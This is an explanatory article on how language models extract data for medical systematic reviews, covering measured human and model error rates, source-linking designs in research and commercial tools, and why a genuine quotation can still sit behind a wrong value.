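# Human verification of medical evidence extracted by language models: source links and expert review

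## Data extraction in systematic reviews and how often people get it wrong

A systematic review answers a health question by gathering the studies that have tested it and combining their results, under rules the review team sets in advance. According to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026), the team usually writes a protocol, searches databases, screens every record against inclusion criteria, pulls the key data out of each study that qualifies (data extraction), judges the quality of those studies and pools their results statistically. Most clinical guidelines draw on such reviews. Data extraction is the sixth of ten steps in *Collecting data* (2022), a training session from Cochrane, an international research network whose handbook and standards guide many review teams.

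Language models, the software behind chatbots, now do part of this copying. One common safeguard is to attach a source link to each extracted value and have an expert check the value against the source. The link is a stored pointer to the page, quotation or region of the study report that supports the value. Whether this is safe enough for medical evidence depends partly on how well people extract data unaided, which they do less well than one might expect of work that looks clerical.

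### The extraction form

Take an invented trial. Investigators randomised 240 adults with heart failure, 120 to a new drug and 120 to placebo, and counted deaths. After 12 months 12 people in the drug arm and 18 in the placebo arm had died. The article also has the six-month counts, 7 and 10. A review team that had chosen 12-month mortality as its outcome might complete a form like this:

| Data item | Entry | Where found |
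|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised, two parallel arms | Methods, p. 2 |
| Participants, drug arm | 120 | Flow diagram, p. 3 |
| Participants, placebo arm | 120 | Flow diagram, p. 3 |
| Deaths at 12 months, drug arm | 12 | Results table, p. 5 |
| Deaths at 12 months, placebo arm | 18 | Results table, p. 5 |
| Losses to follow-up | Not reported | – |
| Funding | Public research council | Footnote, p. 9 |

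Each row is a data item, a field the team extracts from every study. The four numbers on participants and deaths make up a two-by-two table, which the team uses to calculate the trial's effect as a risk ratio of (12/120) ÷ (18/120), or 0.67. Real forms are much longer, because reviewers also need details of eligibility, dosage, measurement scales, withdrawals and possible sources of bias.

Recording where extracted information came from predates language models. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) advise extractors to note where in a report they found each piece of information. They also advise against questions that people can leave blank. An entry of "not reported" shows that somebody looked for the information, which an empty field does not.

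### Two people, two procedures

Review teams guard against mistakes mainly by involving a second person. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a trial protocol, describes two ways to do this. In single extraction with verification, one person completes the form. A second person, the more experienced of the pair in this trial, then checks it against the article, changes any answer that looks wrong and may discuss it with the first. In dual independent extraction, both people complete the form without seeing each other's entries. They then compare the two versions and settle the differences, a step called adjudication.

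The procedures catch different mistakes. If two people independently enter 12 and 7 for the same data item, the mismatch shows that someone made a mistake, and Li and colleagues note that most disagreements come from a plain error by one extractor. If both people copy the six-month figure, their entries agree and the error remains. A verifier, like anyone who checks a language model's output, is given a value and has to notice unprompted that it is wrong.

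Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, a list of numbered standards, requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently and calls this "highly desirable" for study characteristics. It explains that outcome data feed directly into the synthesis and therefore affect the conclusions. In the invented trial, two people would need to extract the participant and death counts independently, while one person could enter the design and the funder. The Handbook chapter's minimum for double extraction also includes items that require subjective interpretation. The chapter warns that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors.

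### Measured error rates

*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest audit of published reviews. The researchers rebuilt the two-by-two tables for 201 systematic reviews of adverse events, published between 2015 and 2020, from the trial articles, registry entries and company websites. They recorded an error wherever the data in a meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of several trials) differed from these sources. They could not reproduce the data of 1,762 of 10,386 trials (17.0%). At least one such trial appeared in 66.8% of the 829 meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. Yet 83% of these reviews stated that two people had extracted the data.

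Experiments can measure extraction errors more closely because the investigators know the right answers and can count every data item. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 100 postgraduate students in China to extract two-by-two tables from 20 trials. Afterwards, 43 pairs of students compared their entries and agreed on a final version. The paper cites two earlier trials that compared dual extraction with verification, one by Buscemi and colleagues and one that Saldanha's team had planned.

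| Experiment | One person alone | One person, then verification | Two people independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi, 2006 | – | 17.7% | 14.5% |
| Trial planned by Saldanha and colleagues, published 2019 | – | 16% | 15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | 35% | – | 22% |

*Share of data items with an error.*

A second person clearly helps, but the choice between the two procedures has mattered much less, with a difference of about three percentage points in one trial and one in the other. Either procedure still leaves substantial error. The 2024 version of the Chinese trial is titled *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*.

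Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, found a lower figure in a study within reviews, which is an experiment on methods run inside real systematic reviews. It covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items from six reviews in progress. In the arm without AI, 11.0% of items were incorrect. Adjudicators classed 2.7% as major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected.

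### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread in reported error rates arises because researchers count different units. The students in the Chinese trial got 35% of individual numbers wrong when working alone, but 62% of the trials they extracted contained at least one wrong number. If their errors had fallen at random across the four cells of each table, the second figure would have been about 82%, so mistakes cluster in difficult trials. Adjudication reduced the two rates to 22% and 42%. Even if 85% of reviews contain errors, the large majority of their data items could still be correct.

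Reported error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, gathered the studies available by the end of 2016. One study compared three reviews that covered the same eight trials and found error rates from 8% to 42%. The 42% was for selection errors, where one review had picked different data from another for the same outcome. Rates of inaccurate data ranged from 8% to 17%. Another study counted an error only when a trial's effect changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations, and still found at least one in 63% of 27 meta-analyses after checking only two trials from each.

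The 17% in the audit of adverse events also covers different kinds of failure. Nearly 30% of those 1,762 failures were "ambiguous", meaning nobody could tell where the reviewers' figure came from, so it may have been right. In another 12.5%, the reviewers had entered zero events for an outcome that the trial never reported. Counting only incorrect numbers and swapped arms leaves 900 trials, or 8.7% of all those audited.

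Error rates also depend on which items are extracted and who extracts them. Outcomes have the most errors, with rates as high as 77% in one evaluation cited by *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*. The evidence on experience conflicts. Mathes and colleagues report a 2010 study in which median error rates stayed between 24% and 26% whether extractors had minimal or substantial experience. Among the Chinese students, however, those with experience made errors in 53% of trials and those without in 68%. The students' rates may have been higher than a professional team's because they were working through 20 articles in a foreign language in a classroom. Unclear outcomes are a less likely cause, since the investigators had chosen trials with simple outcomes and already verified data.

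Every error rate also depends on a reference standard, the set of values that the researchers treat as correct. People compile that standard too, and they can make mistakes, as they can in papers about extraction errors. For example, a 2005 audit found errors in 20 Cochrane reviews. Xu and colleagues report this as 20 out of 34, Saldanha's protocol reports it as 20 out of 42, and Mathes and colleagues give both figures.

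### How a language model extracts data

Earlier software had to be trained separately for each kind of data item. To extract the number of participants, for example, developers collected articles in which people had marked that number and trained a classifier to recognise similar passages. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (2023) covers 76 publications on such methods. In 84% of them, the methods were applied to abstracts, which omit many of the numbers a meta-analysis needs.

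A large language model can extract data without labeled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot extraction. Its developers have already trained it on very large collections of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Software converts the article's PDF into text, using optical character recognition for scanned pages, and the user adds a prompt. The sample prompt in Gartlehner's slides assigns the model the role of an expert reviewer, lists and defines the data items, and includes instructions to enter "not reported" where the document has no answer and to calculate missing numbers where possible. The model receives the article and prompt together and generates the entries token by token.

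A language model's entries are not necessarily copied from the article. In one of Gartlehner's examples, the article listed only the number of men in each arm of a trial, and Claude calculated the number of women by subtraction. Its figures were correct but did not appear in the article. The same process can produce a plausible number with no basis in the article, and it can produce different numbers on different days. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ran three models from 2024 on the same 36 studies in three sessions. Between 45% and 66% of outcome data entries matched across the sessions, depending on the model.

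Published accuracy figures for models vary as widely as those for people. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) cites results from 70–75% for yes-or-no outcomes to 96.2% for the data elements of ten articles. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and differences in unit, definition and choice of items affect these figures as they do the human ones.

### Four kinds of error and three measures

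Extraction errors fall into four kinds, which the invented trial can illustrate:

- An omission leaves out a value that the report contains. The form has "not reported" for deaths in the drug arm, although the results table lists 12.
- A wrong value is a miscopied or miscalculated figure, such as 21 deaths for 12.
- A context error is a number that is printed in the report but belongs to another arm, time point, population or outcome. Entering 7, the six-month count, would turn the risk ratio from 0.67 into 0.39.
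- A fabrication has no basis in the report at all, such as nine losses to follow-up in a trial whose article is silent on the matter.

Researchers classify these errors differently. Oami and colleagues count both context errors and other wrong values as "incorrect data". The audit of adverse events lists under "numerical error" a meta-analysis that reported 482 patients with heart failure in one arm of a trial, when the correct number was 68. This is a context error in the terms used here, because 482 was the number of people who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. Anyone who searched the article for "482" would have found it. Checking by a second person gives little protection against one type of context error, placing numbers under the wrong arm. When the Chinese students compared entries, the share of trials with incorrect numbers fell from 52% to 30%, but the share with numbers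 under the wrong arm rose from 10% to 13%.

Omissions are the most common extraction error in several studies. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, 83 of the 164 AI errors were omissions and 14 were invented data. The pattern was similar for people in the human-only arm of Gartlehner's study, where extractors missed 6.5% of items and put 1.9% in the wrong place, and adjudicators classed 0.5% as fabricated.

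Three measures summarise such counts. Suppose a form has 100 data items, 80 of which the article reports:

| Entry on the form | Value is in the article | Value is not in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 70 | – |
| Wrong value or context error | 4 | – |
| Fabricated value | – | 2 |
| "Not reported" | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Accuracy, the share of all entries that are correct, including justified "not reported" entries, is (70 + 18) ÷ 100, or 88%. Sensitivity (also called recall), the share of available values extracted correctly, is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value (also called precision), the share of entered values that are correct, is 70 ÷ 76, or 92%. Omissions lower sensitivity but don't affect positive predictive value, so a cautious extractor who enters only the easy numbers can have a very high positive predictive value.

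Studies do not always count this way. Gartlehner reports a precision of 99% for human-only extraction, although 3.3% of the items were misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated. Precision could not have exceeded 97% if those items had been counted as in the table above. The three measures also do not distinguish a missing funder from a wrong number of deaths. When a person reviews the extracted values, the most important measure is residual error, the share of values still wrong afterwards. If a reviewer corrected nine of the twelve mistakes in the table and introduced none, residual error would be 3%.

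### What "safe enough" could mean

One possible standard is that extraction with AI should be no worse than the human procedure it replaces. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, plan trials of AI tools with a human-only process as the control. This test is realistic, but how strict it is depends on the comparator. A tool with 20% errors would be more accurate than the paired students in China but less accurate than the verified extractions of 2006. The standard also needs a margin to define "no worse". Zhu's team decided beforehand that a difference of five percentage points would matter, and a review of rare deaths might need a much smaller margin.

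A fixed limit on remaining errors avoids relying on a fallible comparator. It requires agreement on what to count, because a 5% error limit across data items would still allow ten wrong numbers among 200 outcome values.

Under the third standard, errors are tolerable as long as they leave the review's conclusion unchanged. This comes closest to what patients and clinicians need, and many errors would pass, since correcting the data changed statistical significance in only 6.6% of the 288 meta-analyses that Xu's team could recalculate. But a review team can apply the test only once it has the correct values, and the result depends on which values are wrong. An extraction with 3% residual error could meet both of the other standards and fail this one if the errors included the death count of the largest trial.

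## Linking each extracted value to its source

A reviewer who doubts an extracted death count has to find its source in the article. Without a source link, this can mean rereading the article. A good link takes the reviewer directly to the relevant line of the table. To produce these links, the review team first defines each data item. A parser then turns the PDF into text and images, a language model returns a value with the evidence for it, and other software finds that evidence on the page and highlights it.

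Three research systems show the main designs. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrialMind, which assists with a review from the literature search to the pooled result. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes EviStreams, which serves a group that keeps dental guidelines up to date. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that fills in a large evidence table on advanced prostate cancer.

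### Defining the data item

The team defines each value before the model extracts it, because the definition determines which answer is correct. "Number of participants" could mean everyone randomised, everyone who took a dose or everyone in the final analysis, and an article may give all three. A model can return any of these numbers with a link to a real passage, which shows that the number is in the article but not that it is the one the team wanted.

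In EviStreams a definition has four parts. For the invented heart failure trial, the entry for deaths in the drug arm might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Participants in the drug arm who died from any cause within 12 months of randomisation |
| Hints | Look in the main results table and the text on the primary outcome |
| Rules | Return a whole number. Do not return the six-month count |
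| Examples | 34 |

The reviewer writes the description, and the software never changes it. A language model drafts the hints and rules, and the reviewer edits them after a pilot, typically on three to five papers. Keeping the parts separate makes faults easier to find. If the model returns the six-month count, the rule probably needs rewording. If it returns "not reported", the hint may be sending it to the wrong part of the article.

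EviSearch puts similar content into a single definition, which specifies the statistic, population, arm, time point and unit, and what to do when a publication reports the quantity under another name or not at all. The software drafts these definitions from the column headings and one example row, and adds questions for the team where a heading is ambiguous. Commercial tools also rely on definitions. Elicit, an AI research tool, advises users to write down everything they would tell a human data labeller, such as to give the number of participants at the end of the study, not at an earlier point.

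### How much fuller definitions help

Kosuri and colleagues measured how the additional detail affects accuracy. They used 125 studies from completed reviews on four subjects: tests for oral cancer, antibiotics in jaw surgery, gum disease treatment in people with diabetes, and ibuprofen for children's pain after surgery. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) extracted the data once with the full definitions and once with the descriptions alone. The team compared both sets of extracted data with the values the original reviewers had agreed on.

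The score was F1, which combines precision and recall (the positive predictive value and sensitivity of the previous section) in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The form with 100 data items in the previous section had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.875, which gives an F1 of 0.90. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays near the lower of the two. An extractor with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.15 has an F1 of only 0.26, because high precision on the few values it enters doesn't make up for the many it omits. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of separate fields, and each field counts equally however many values it contains.

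Fuller definitions improved macro-F1 in 40 of 51 comparisons, which covered 17 forms and three models. The mean gain was 0.049, far above the median of 0.014, because one form accounts for more than half of the total gain. This form describes the index test, the diagnostic test whose accuracy an oral cancer study measures. Without hints, rules and examples, Claude's score on it fell from 0.724 to 0.247. The other two models' scores fell by similar amounts, and in all three the cause was a sharp drop in recall. Leaving that form out reduces the mean gain to 0.023. On the ibuprofen trials, fuller definitions helped in 8 of 15 comparisons, and the average effect was about zero.

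Kosuri and colleagues conclude that the definition affects quality far more than the choice of model does, but their form-by-form results support a weaker claim. The median gap between the best and worst model was 0.031, about twice the median gain from fuller definitions. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of model choice, because the widest gap among three scores tends to exceed the gap between two. On a typical form, the two choices seem to matter about equally, and definitions become decisive where a field is ambiguous or follows a convention that its name doesn't reveal.

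The gains may also be smaller in a new review, because the team had refined its hints, rules and examples on pilot papers from the same reviews that it later scored. The antibiotics review had only ten trials, so a pilot of the usual size would have covered a third to a half of them. The team also used Claude, one of the three models, to judge the 34% of comparisons that involved free text.

Ahuja and colleagues found gains of a similar size. Accuracy was 89.91% with automatically drafted definitions, 91.04% after three rounds of revision, and 91.70% after they added notes on conventions that apply to several columns. One author, who could see the publications but not the reference values or scores, made the revisions. A gain of one or two percentage points is modest, but it requires only some editing by the review team, and the pilot also shows which fields the model gets wrong before it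 has filled in hundreds of them.

### From PDF to text, images and coordinates

A PDF is essentially a set of instructions for drawing characters and lines at fixed positions on a page. Many PDFs contain no record that a 12 in a table belongs to the row for deaths and the column for the drug arm, so the parser has to work this out from the layout. If the parser shifts a column, the model receives a table with the placebo deaths under the drug heading. The model may then copy the number exactly as it appears in the parsed table and still assign it to the wrong arm.

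The parser in EviSearch produces the text of each page, labels its parts as text, table or figure, and saves an image of the page. One extraction agent (a language model with its own instructions and tools) receives the whole text followed by all the page images. A second agent searches the parsed text and retrieves only the pages it needs, so it can't find a number that appears only in a figure. EviStreams converts the PDF to Markdown, a plain text format with simple marks for headings and tables. TrialMind accepts PDF or XML files, splits the content into chunks and gives each chunk an identifier, which is later used to locate the source.

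Software cannot link a value to a source it never received. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that parses only text and therefore misses information in tables and figures. For each question, the tool selects the three most relevant passages, the model picks an answer from a fixed list, and the tool returns that answer without a pointer to the passage. The invented trial reports its death counts in a results table, so such a tool would have neither the value nor a source. Data in supplementary files can be missed in the same way. Wang and colleagues classified 76 errors that TrialMind made in extracting trial results, and in ten of them the data were outside the input, for example in an appendix.

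Parsing also affects what a reviewer can detect. If the parser shifts a column in a table, a reviewer can notice the error by looking at the original page, but the parsed passage alone shows only the same faulty table that the model was given.

### Returning a value with its evidence

Ahuja and colleagues define the extraction task formally. The input is a publication D and a schema S = {(c₁, d₁), …, (cₙ, dₙ)}, in which each c is a column of the evidence table and each d is its definition in ordinary language. Their schema has 133 columns, ranging from trial design to adverse events. For every column the system has to return one of two things:

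- a value v with an attribution a = (p, q, m), where p is the page, q a supporting quote and m the modality (text, table or figure)
- the label NR, for "not reported"

For deaths in the drug arm of the invented trial, v would be 12, p would be 5, m would be "table", and q might be the table row "Death from any cause at 12 months: 12 (10%), 18 (15%)".

Wang and colleagues use a simpler format, in which TrialMind returns each value with the identifiers of the chunks that support it. EviStreams returns a verbatim quote and its page number. In both systems, the language model generates this evidence as part of its output, just as it generates the value, so a quote does not prove how the model arrived at the value and can itself be wrong. Software can easily detect an invented quote by searching the article for it, but a genuine quote about the wrong time point will pass that search.

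Models may skip rows in large tables or mix them up. To keep values from being assigned to the wrong row, Kosuri and colleagues have the model first extract a few columns that identify each row, such as the drug and dose, and then extract each row in a separate request. This has not clearly made extraction more accurate. Replacing their whole multi-step procedure with a single prompt changed overall F1 by at most 0.036, and sometimes improved it.

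A "not reported" (NR) entry is the hardest to link because no passage in the article corresponds to it. EviSearch accepts an NR entry only if the model lists the pages it has read and states what they report on the subject. If the model overlooked the deaths on page 5 of the invented article because it never read that page, the list shows the reviewer where to look. But if the model listed page 5, the reviewer has to read the page again to discover the error, so the link saves little work.

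### Finding and highlighting the evidence

A page number and a quote still leave the reviewer to find the right spot. In the invented article a search for "12" would stop at every mention of "12 months" and at each "120" before reaching the deaths. EviSearch tries three kinds of target in order:

1. It looks for the value as it appears in print. If the value occurs more than once, the software chooses the occurrence closest to the supporting quote and to the terms of the column.
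2. For a calculated value, it looks for the numbers that went into the calculation.
3. If neither is available, it marks the supporting passage.

The system stores the coordinates of the PDF region it finds as the source of each extracted value. When a reviewer selects a cell in the evidence table, the interface opens the PDF at the page containing that region and highlights it.

The three systems therefore give reviewers links of different precision:

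| System | Stored with each value | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| TrialMind | Identifiers of one or more text chunks | The source text, after a click on the value |
| EviStreams | Verbatim quote and page | The quote and its page in the original PDF |
| EviSearch | Page, quote, modality and coordinates | The original page with the value, its inputs or a passage highlighted |

A chunk of text takes the longest to check, but it may include the sentence that explains which patients the number refers to. Quotes are quick to read and work well for facts stated in prose, such as the country or funder, but less well for tables. A quoted row such as "12 (10%), 18 (15%)" does not show which number is for the drug group, because the quote leaves out the column headings. A highlighted region on the original page keeps the headings in view, though the reviewer still has to read them. None of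 the three papers tested whether reviewers catch more errors with one kind of link than with another.

Ahuja and colleagues report that every value in the EviSearch table had a page and a quote, and that the software found a region to highlight for 99.1% of values. For 73% of numeric values, the highlighted region contained every number in the value, and for another 9% it contained some of them. The remaining 18% were values that do not appear on the cited page, such as calculated ones.

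The drop from 99.1% to 73% is the most useful of these results for a reviewer. Since nearly all values have a highlight, most of the 18% must have one that shows either the inputs or a related passage instead of the value itself. In these cases the reviewer has to work out how the highlighted text leads to the entry.

The 100% is unsurprising, because each extraction agent working alone also supplied a page and quote for nearly all its values (99.7% for one and 100% for the other), so models cite readily when the output format requires it. The figure also counts how many values have a source, not how many are correct. The table was 91.70% accurate, even though a separate step had reread each value on its cited page.

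Values must also stay linked to their sources after corrections. In EviStreams, a reviewer who changes a value attaches a new supporting quote. The system keeps the AI pre-fill, both reviewers' entries and the adjudicator's decision together, so anyone can later see how the final value was reached. EviSearch also records which version of the team's notes on conventions was in force during each extraction run. If the team later decides to count analysed participants instead of randomised ones, it can identify the values that followed the old convention, even though their links to the article may still be correct.

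### Links for calculated values

Many values on an extraction form do not appear in the article. A meta-analysis may need a count when the article gives only a percentage, or a total when it gives only subgroup figures. A link can then lead only to the numbers from which the value was calculated. The reviewer has to check that these are the right numbers, that the formula is appropriate and that the arithmetic is correct.

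TrialMind handles trial results in three steps. The model first copies the passages about the outcome, then lists the relevant numbers in them, such as group size and the proportion who responded. Finally, it writes a short Python program that converts those numbers into a standard table. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the calculation transparent, because a reviewer can read the code and trace its inputs back to the copied passages.

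Running code instead of having the model do the arithmetic removes most calculation errors, but the model can still misinterpret what the numbers represent. Suppose an article reports a mean "± 1.5" for 100 participants. If 1.5 is a standard error, the standard deviation is 1.5 × √100, or 15. If 1.5 is already the standard deviation, the same calculation gives a value ten times too large. Similarly, if an article lists 9 cases of severe nausea and 3 of severe vomiting, the total is 12 events but possibly fewer than 12 patients, because some may have had both.

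Wang and colleagues compared this procedure with one in which GPT-4 received a minimal prompt and people did the calculations. TrialMind was correct for 65% to 84% of results, depending on the type of cancer treatment, and GPT-4 for 50% to 54%. They attribute much of TrialMind's advantage to finding the right data, since GPT-4 often started from the wrong numbers. Both systems used models from early 2024, so these rates are out of date. Only three of TrialMind's 76 errors were fabrications, and they were easy to spot because they had no source link.

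When the model calculates a value, EviSearch takes the input numbers from the arithmetic in the model's reasoning and highlights them on the cited page. If the model has not written out its arithmetic, or if it read the value from a figure, the interface opens the cited page without a highlight.

Even a link to the correct inputs may not be enough to verify the result. Suppose a report says that 38% of 212 patients responded to a treatment, and the meta-analysis needs the number of responders. Multiplying gives 0.38 × 212 = 80.56, which is not a possible number of people. The report is compatible with two counts:

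| Responders | Share of 212 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 37.3% | 37% |
| 80 | 37.7% | 38% |
| 81 | 38.2% | 38% |
| 82 | 38.7% | 39% |

If a report says that 38% of 212 patients responded, multiplying the two numbers gives 80.56 patients. A program that rounds to the nearest whole number returns 81, and one that drops the decimals returns 80. In both cases the correct highlights are "38%" and "212". The reviewer can confirm that both numbers are in the report and that the code ran properly, and still not know whether 80 or 81 patients responded.

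A percentage rounded to a whole number is compatible with about n/100 different counts in a group of n people, which is about ten for a group of 1,000 and never more than one for a group of fewer than 100. This ambiguity matters more when the outcome is rare. Using 81 responders instead of 80 increases the response rate by about 1% in relative terms, which will rarely affect a conclusion. But if the reported stroke rate were 1% of the 212 patients, the count could be two or three, and using three instead of two would increase the risk by half.

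The denominator can also be uncertain. If the 38% referred only to the 205 patients who completed treatment, there would be 77 or 78 responders. A link to "212" in the flow diagram would then lead to a real figure for the wrong population.

Sometimes another part of the report resolves the question, such as a table with percentages to one decimal place or a count of patients who did not respond. If not, the team can ask the investigators or apply a fixed rule. The team could sensibly extract the percentage and the denominator as two data items, each with its own link, and calculate the count the same way for every trial. The reviewer then checks two numbers that are in the report, and the final table can mark the count as an estimate.

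### What commercial tools offer

Elicit, Covidence and DistillerSR all show reviewers some evidence for extracted values, though their documentation describes quite different products.

Elicit comes closest to the research systems in letting users define any column. According to Elicit's guide to systematic reviews, users test the columns on a pilot set of papers, and after the full extraction they can click any cell to see supporting quotes. Only the more expensive plans include extraction from figures and charts. Elicit also lets two people work without seeing each other's decisions, but the guide describes this for screening papers, not for extraction, so a team that wants two people to check the data has to arrange that itself.

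Covidence, a platform for managing reviews, suggests values for a fixed list of fields. Covidence's *AI feature*, a help page from November 2026, lists 23 study characteristics, including the country, the funding source, the total sample size and the number of withdrawals, but no outcome results. It also describes suggestions for intervention groups. For the invented trial, Covidence could suggest the design and the funder, but none of the four numbers in the risk ratio. Each suggestion comes with a supporting quote "where available", and a reviewer accepts or rejects the suggestion. Kosuri and colleagues compared products in August 2026 and noted that these quotes had no link to their location in the article.

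Covidence has also published separate accuracy figures for values and quotes, which few developers do. Its *Model details* reports tests on 1,373 open-access studies, with language models and people as judges. The two figures are the same or nearly the same for most fields. But for the study's country, precision was 99.2% for the value and 93.9% for the quote, so some correct answers came with quotes that did not support them. The number of withdrawals, one of the few numerical fields on the list, had the lowest precision, at 86.1% for values and 83.5% for quotes.

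DistillerSR has moved furthest towards automation. *Purpose-built GenAI for Literature Reviews*, its white paper on an earlier version, describes a tool that highlighted supporting evidence in the article and gave an explanation and a confidence score. A reviewer had to accept or reject every suggestion and could then link the evidence to the accepted answer. The paper describes human involvement as a fundamental tenet of valid data extraction. It also claims that the design eliminates the risk of hallucinations, but presents no test results to support this.

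In April 2026, DistillerSR (2026) announced that its tool could complete and submit entire extraction forms automatically. According to *AI Assisted (and Automated) Data Extraction* (ITEA 4, 2026), a company entry on the website of the European research programme ITEA, the new version can process 30 questions at once, while the old one took them one at a time. Reviewers can validate the completed forms in bulk. They can also reverse the usual order by extracting the data themselves, before seeing any values from the model, and then having the software check their answers for errors.

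DistillerSR's *Smart Evidence Extraction* advertises linked evidence for both the automated and the supervised mode, so a link in the finished table no longer implies that a person compared the value with the article. Readers of a review need to know who accepted each value as well as where it came from. DistillerSR's reporting feature can show whether a user or the automated function made a decision, as a visiting researcher notes in the University of Ottawa's *AI Tool DistillerSR Cuts Literature Review Time for Healthcare Researchers*. Covidence keeps an internal record of accepted and rejected suggestions that users can't export, so it advises teams that want to report this information to keep their own record.

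## Wrong values behind valid source links

A value can be wrong even when its source link leads to a genuine passage in the right article. In the invented heart failure trial, 12 people in the drug arm and 18 in the placebo arm had died by 12 months. Suppose a model swaps the two numbers and cites the table row "Death from any cause at 12 months: 12 (10%), 18 (15%)" for both. The quote is accurate and contains both values, but the swap raises the risk ratio from 0.67 to 1.50, so a drug that reduced deaths by a third appears to have increased them by half.

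### Three tests of a link

A link supports a value only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the quoted passage exist in the article?
- Does the passage contain the value?
- Does the passage answer the question the data item asks, for the right arm, time point, population and outcome?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it suits the reader's purpose. It argues that on-screen citations often establish only that the source exists, and sometimes do not establish even that.

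Here is how the tests apply to five possible entries for deaths in the drug arm at 12 months:

| Entry | Quote shown with it | Quote exists | Contains the value | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | "21 participants in the drug arm died" | No | Yes | No |
| 21 | The 12-month row of the results table | Yes | No | No |
| 18 | The 12-month row of the results table | Yes | Yes | No, wrong arm |
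| 7 | The six-month row of the results table | Yes | Yes | No, wrong time point |
| 12 | The 12-month row of the results table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can use string matching to check whether a quote appears in the source. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a program removes any quotation marks around the quote and reduces every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space. The program then searches the source for exactly that string. A quote with even one changed digit fails. The test also rejects some useful evidence, such as a quote that joins two sentences from different parts of the article.

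String matching is less reliable for checking whether the quote contains the value. A search for 12 also matches "12 months", and a search for a correct value that the model calculated fails because the value isn't printed anywhere.

String matching cannot check whether the passage answers the question. The row with the 12-month deaths still matches the source if the model assigns the deaths to the wrong arm. The problem also affects facts stated in prose. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, tested Elicit on articles from seven reviews in the environmental and life sciences. In numerous cases, Elicit treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the study had a registered protocol, which is a different document.

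### How often the evidence supports the answer

Windisch and colleagues tested whether genuine quotes from a source also supported the answers they accompanied. They gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither. The models had to include a verbatim quote with every answer except "unclear". Each model classified every abstract three times. The same three models then judged whether each quote justified its answer, given only the answer and the quote.

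| Model | Runs with a quote | Runs with a genuine quote | Answers judged to have support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3% | 83.3% | 73.8–78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 91.2% | 48.0–59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.5% | 91.2% | 67.2–73.5% |

*The ranges in the last column show the lowest and highest figures from the three judges.*

The quotes the models supplied were genuine at least 96% of the time, but the judges accepted far fewer as sufficient evidence. Gemini had the highest F1 of the three models, but its quotes supported its answers least often, which means many of its correct answers came with quotes that did not establish them.

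String matching was therefore a poor indicator of whether an answer was correct. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers with genuine quotes, F1 changed by no more than 0.003 for any model. Keeping only the answers that a judge accepted raised Claude's F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge, but discarded more than a quarter of its answers. These results come from classifying abstracts, and the exact support rates may not apply to numbers from full articles. In addition, an answer of "both" may need support from two separate sentences, but the format allowed only one continuous quote.

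*MedCite* (2025), a paper on medical question answering, defines support more strictly. It counts a statement towards citation recall only if its citations together support all the information in it. Applying this test to an extracted value requires writing the value as a full statement, such as "18 participants in the drug arm had died from any cause by 12 months". The table row supports the number, the outcome and the time point, but not the arm. Such partial support was common in a medical fact-checking study that *MedCite* cites, where the evidence only partially supported 62.4% of claims.

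The largest of these studies, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 medical questions and compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, lacked full support from the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. These models had to find their own sources, whereas a model that extracts trial data receives the article from the user.

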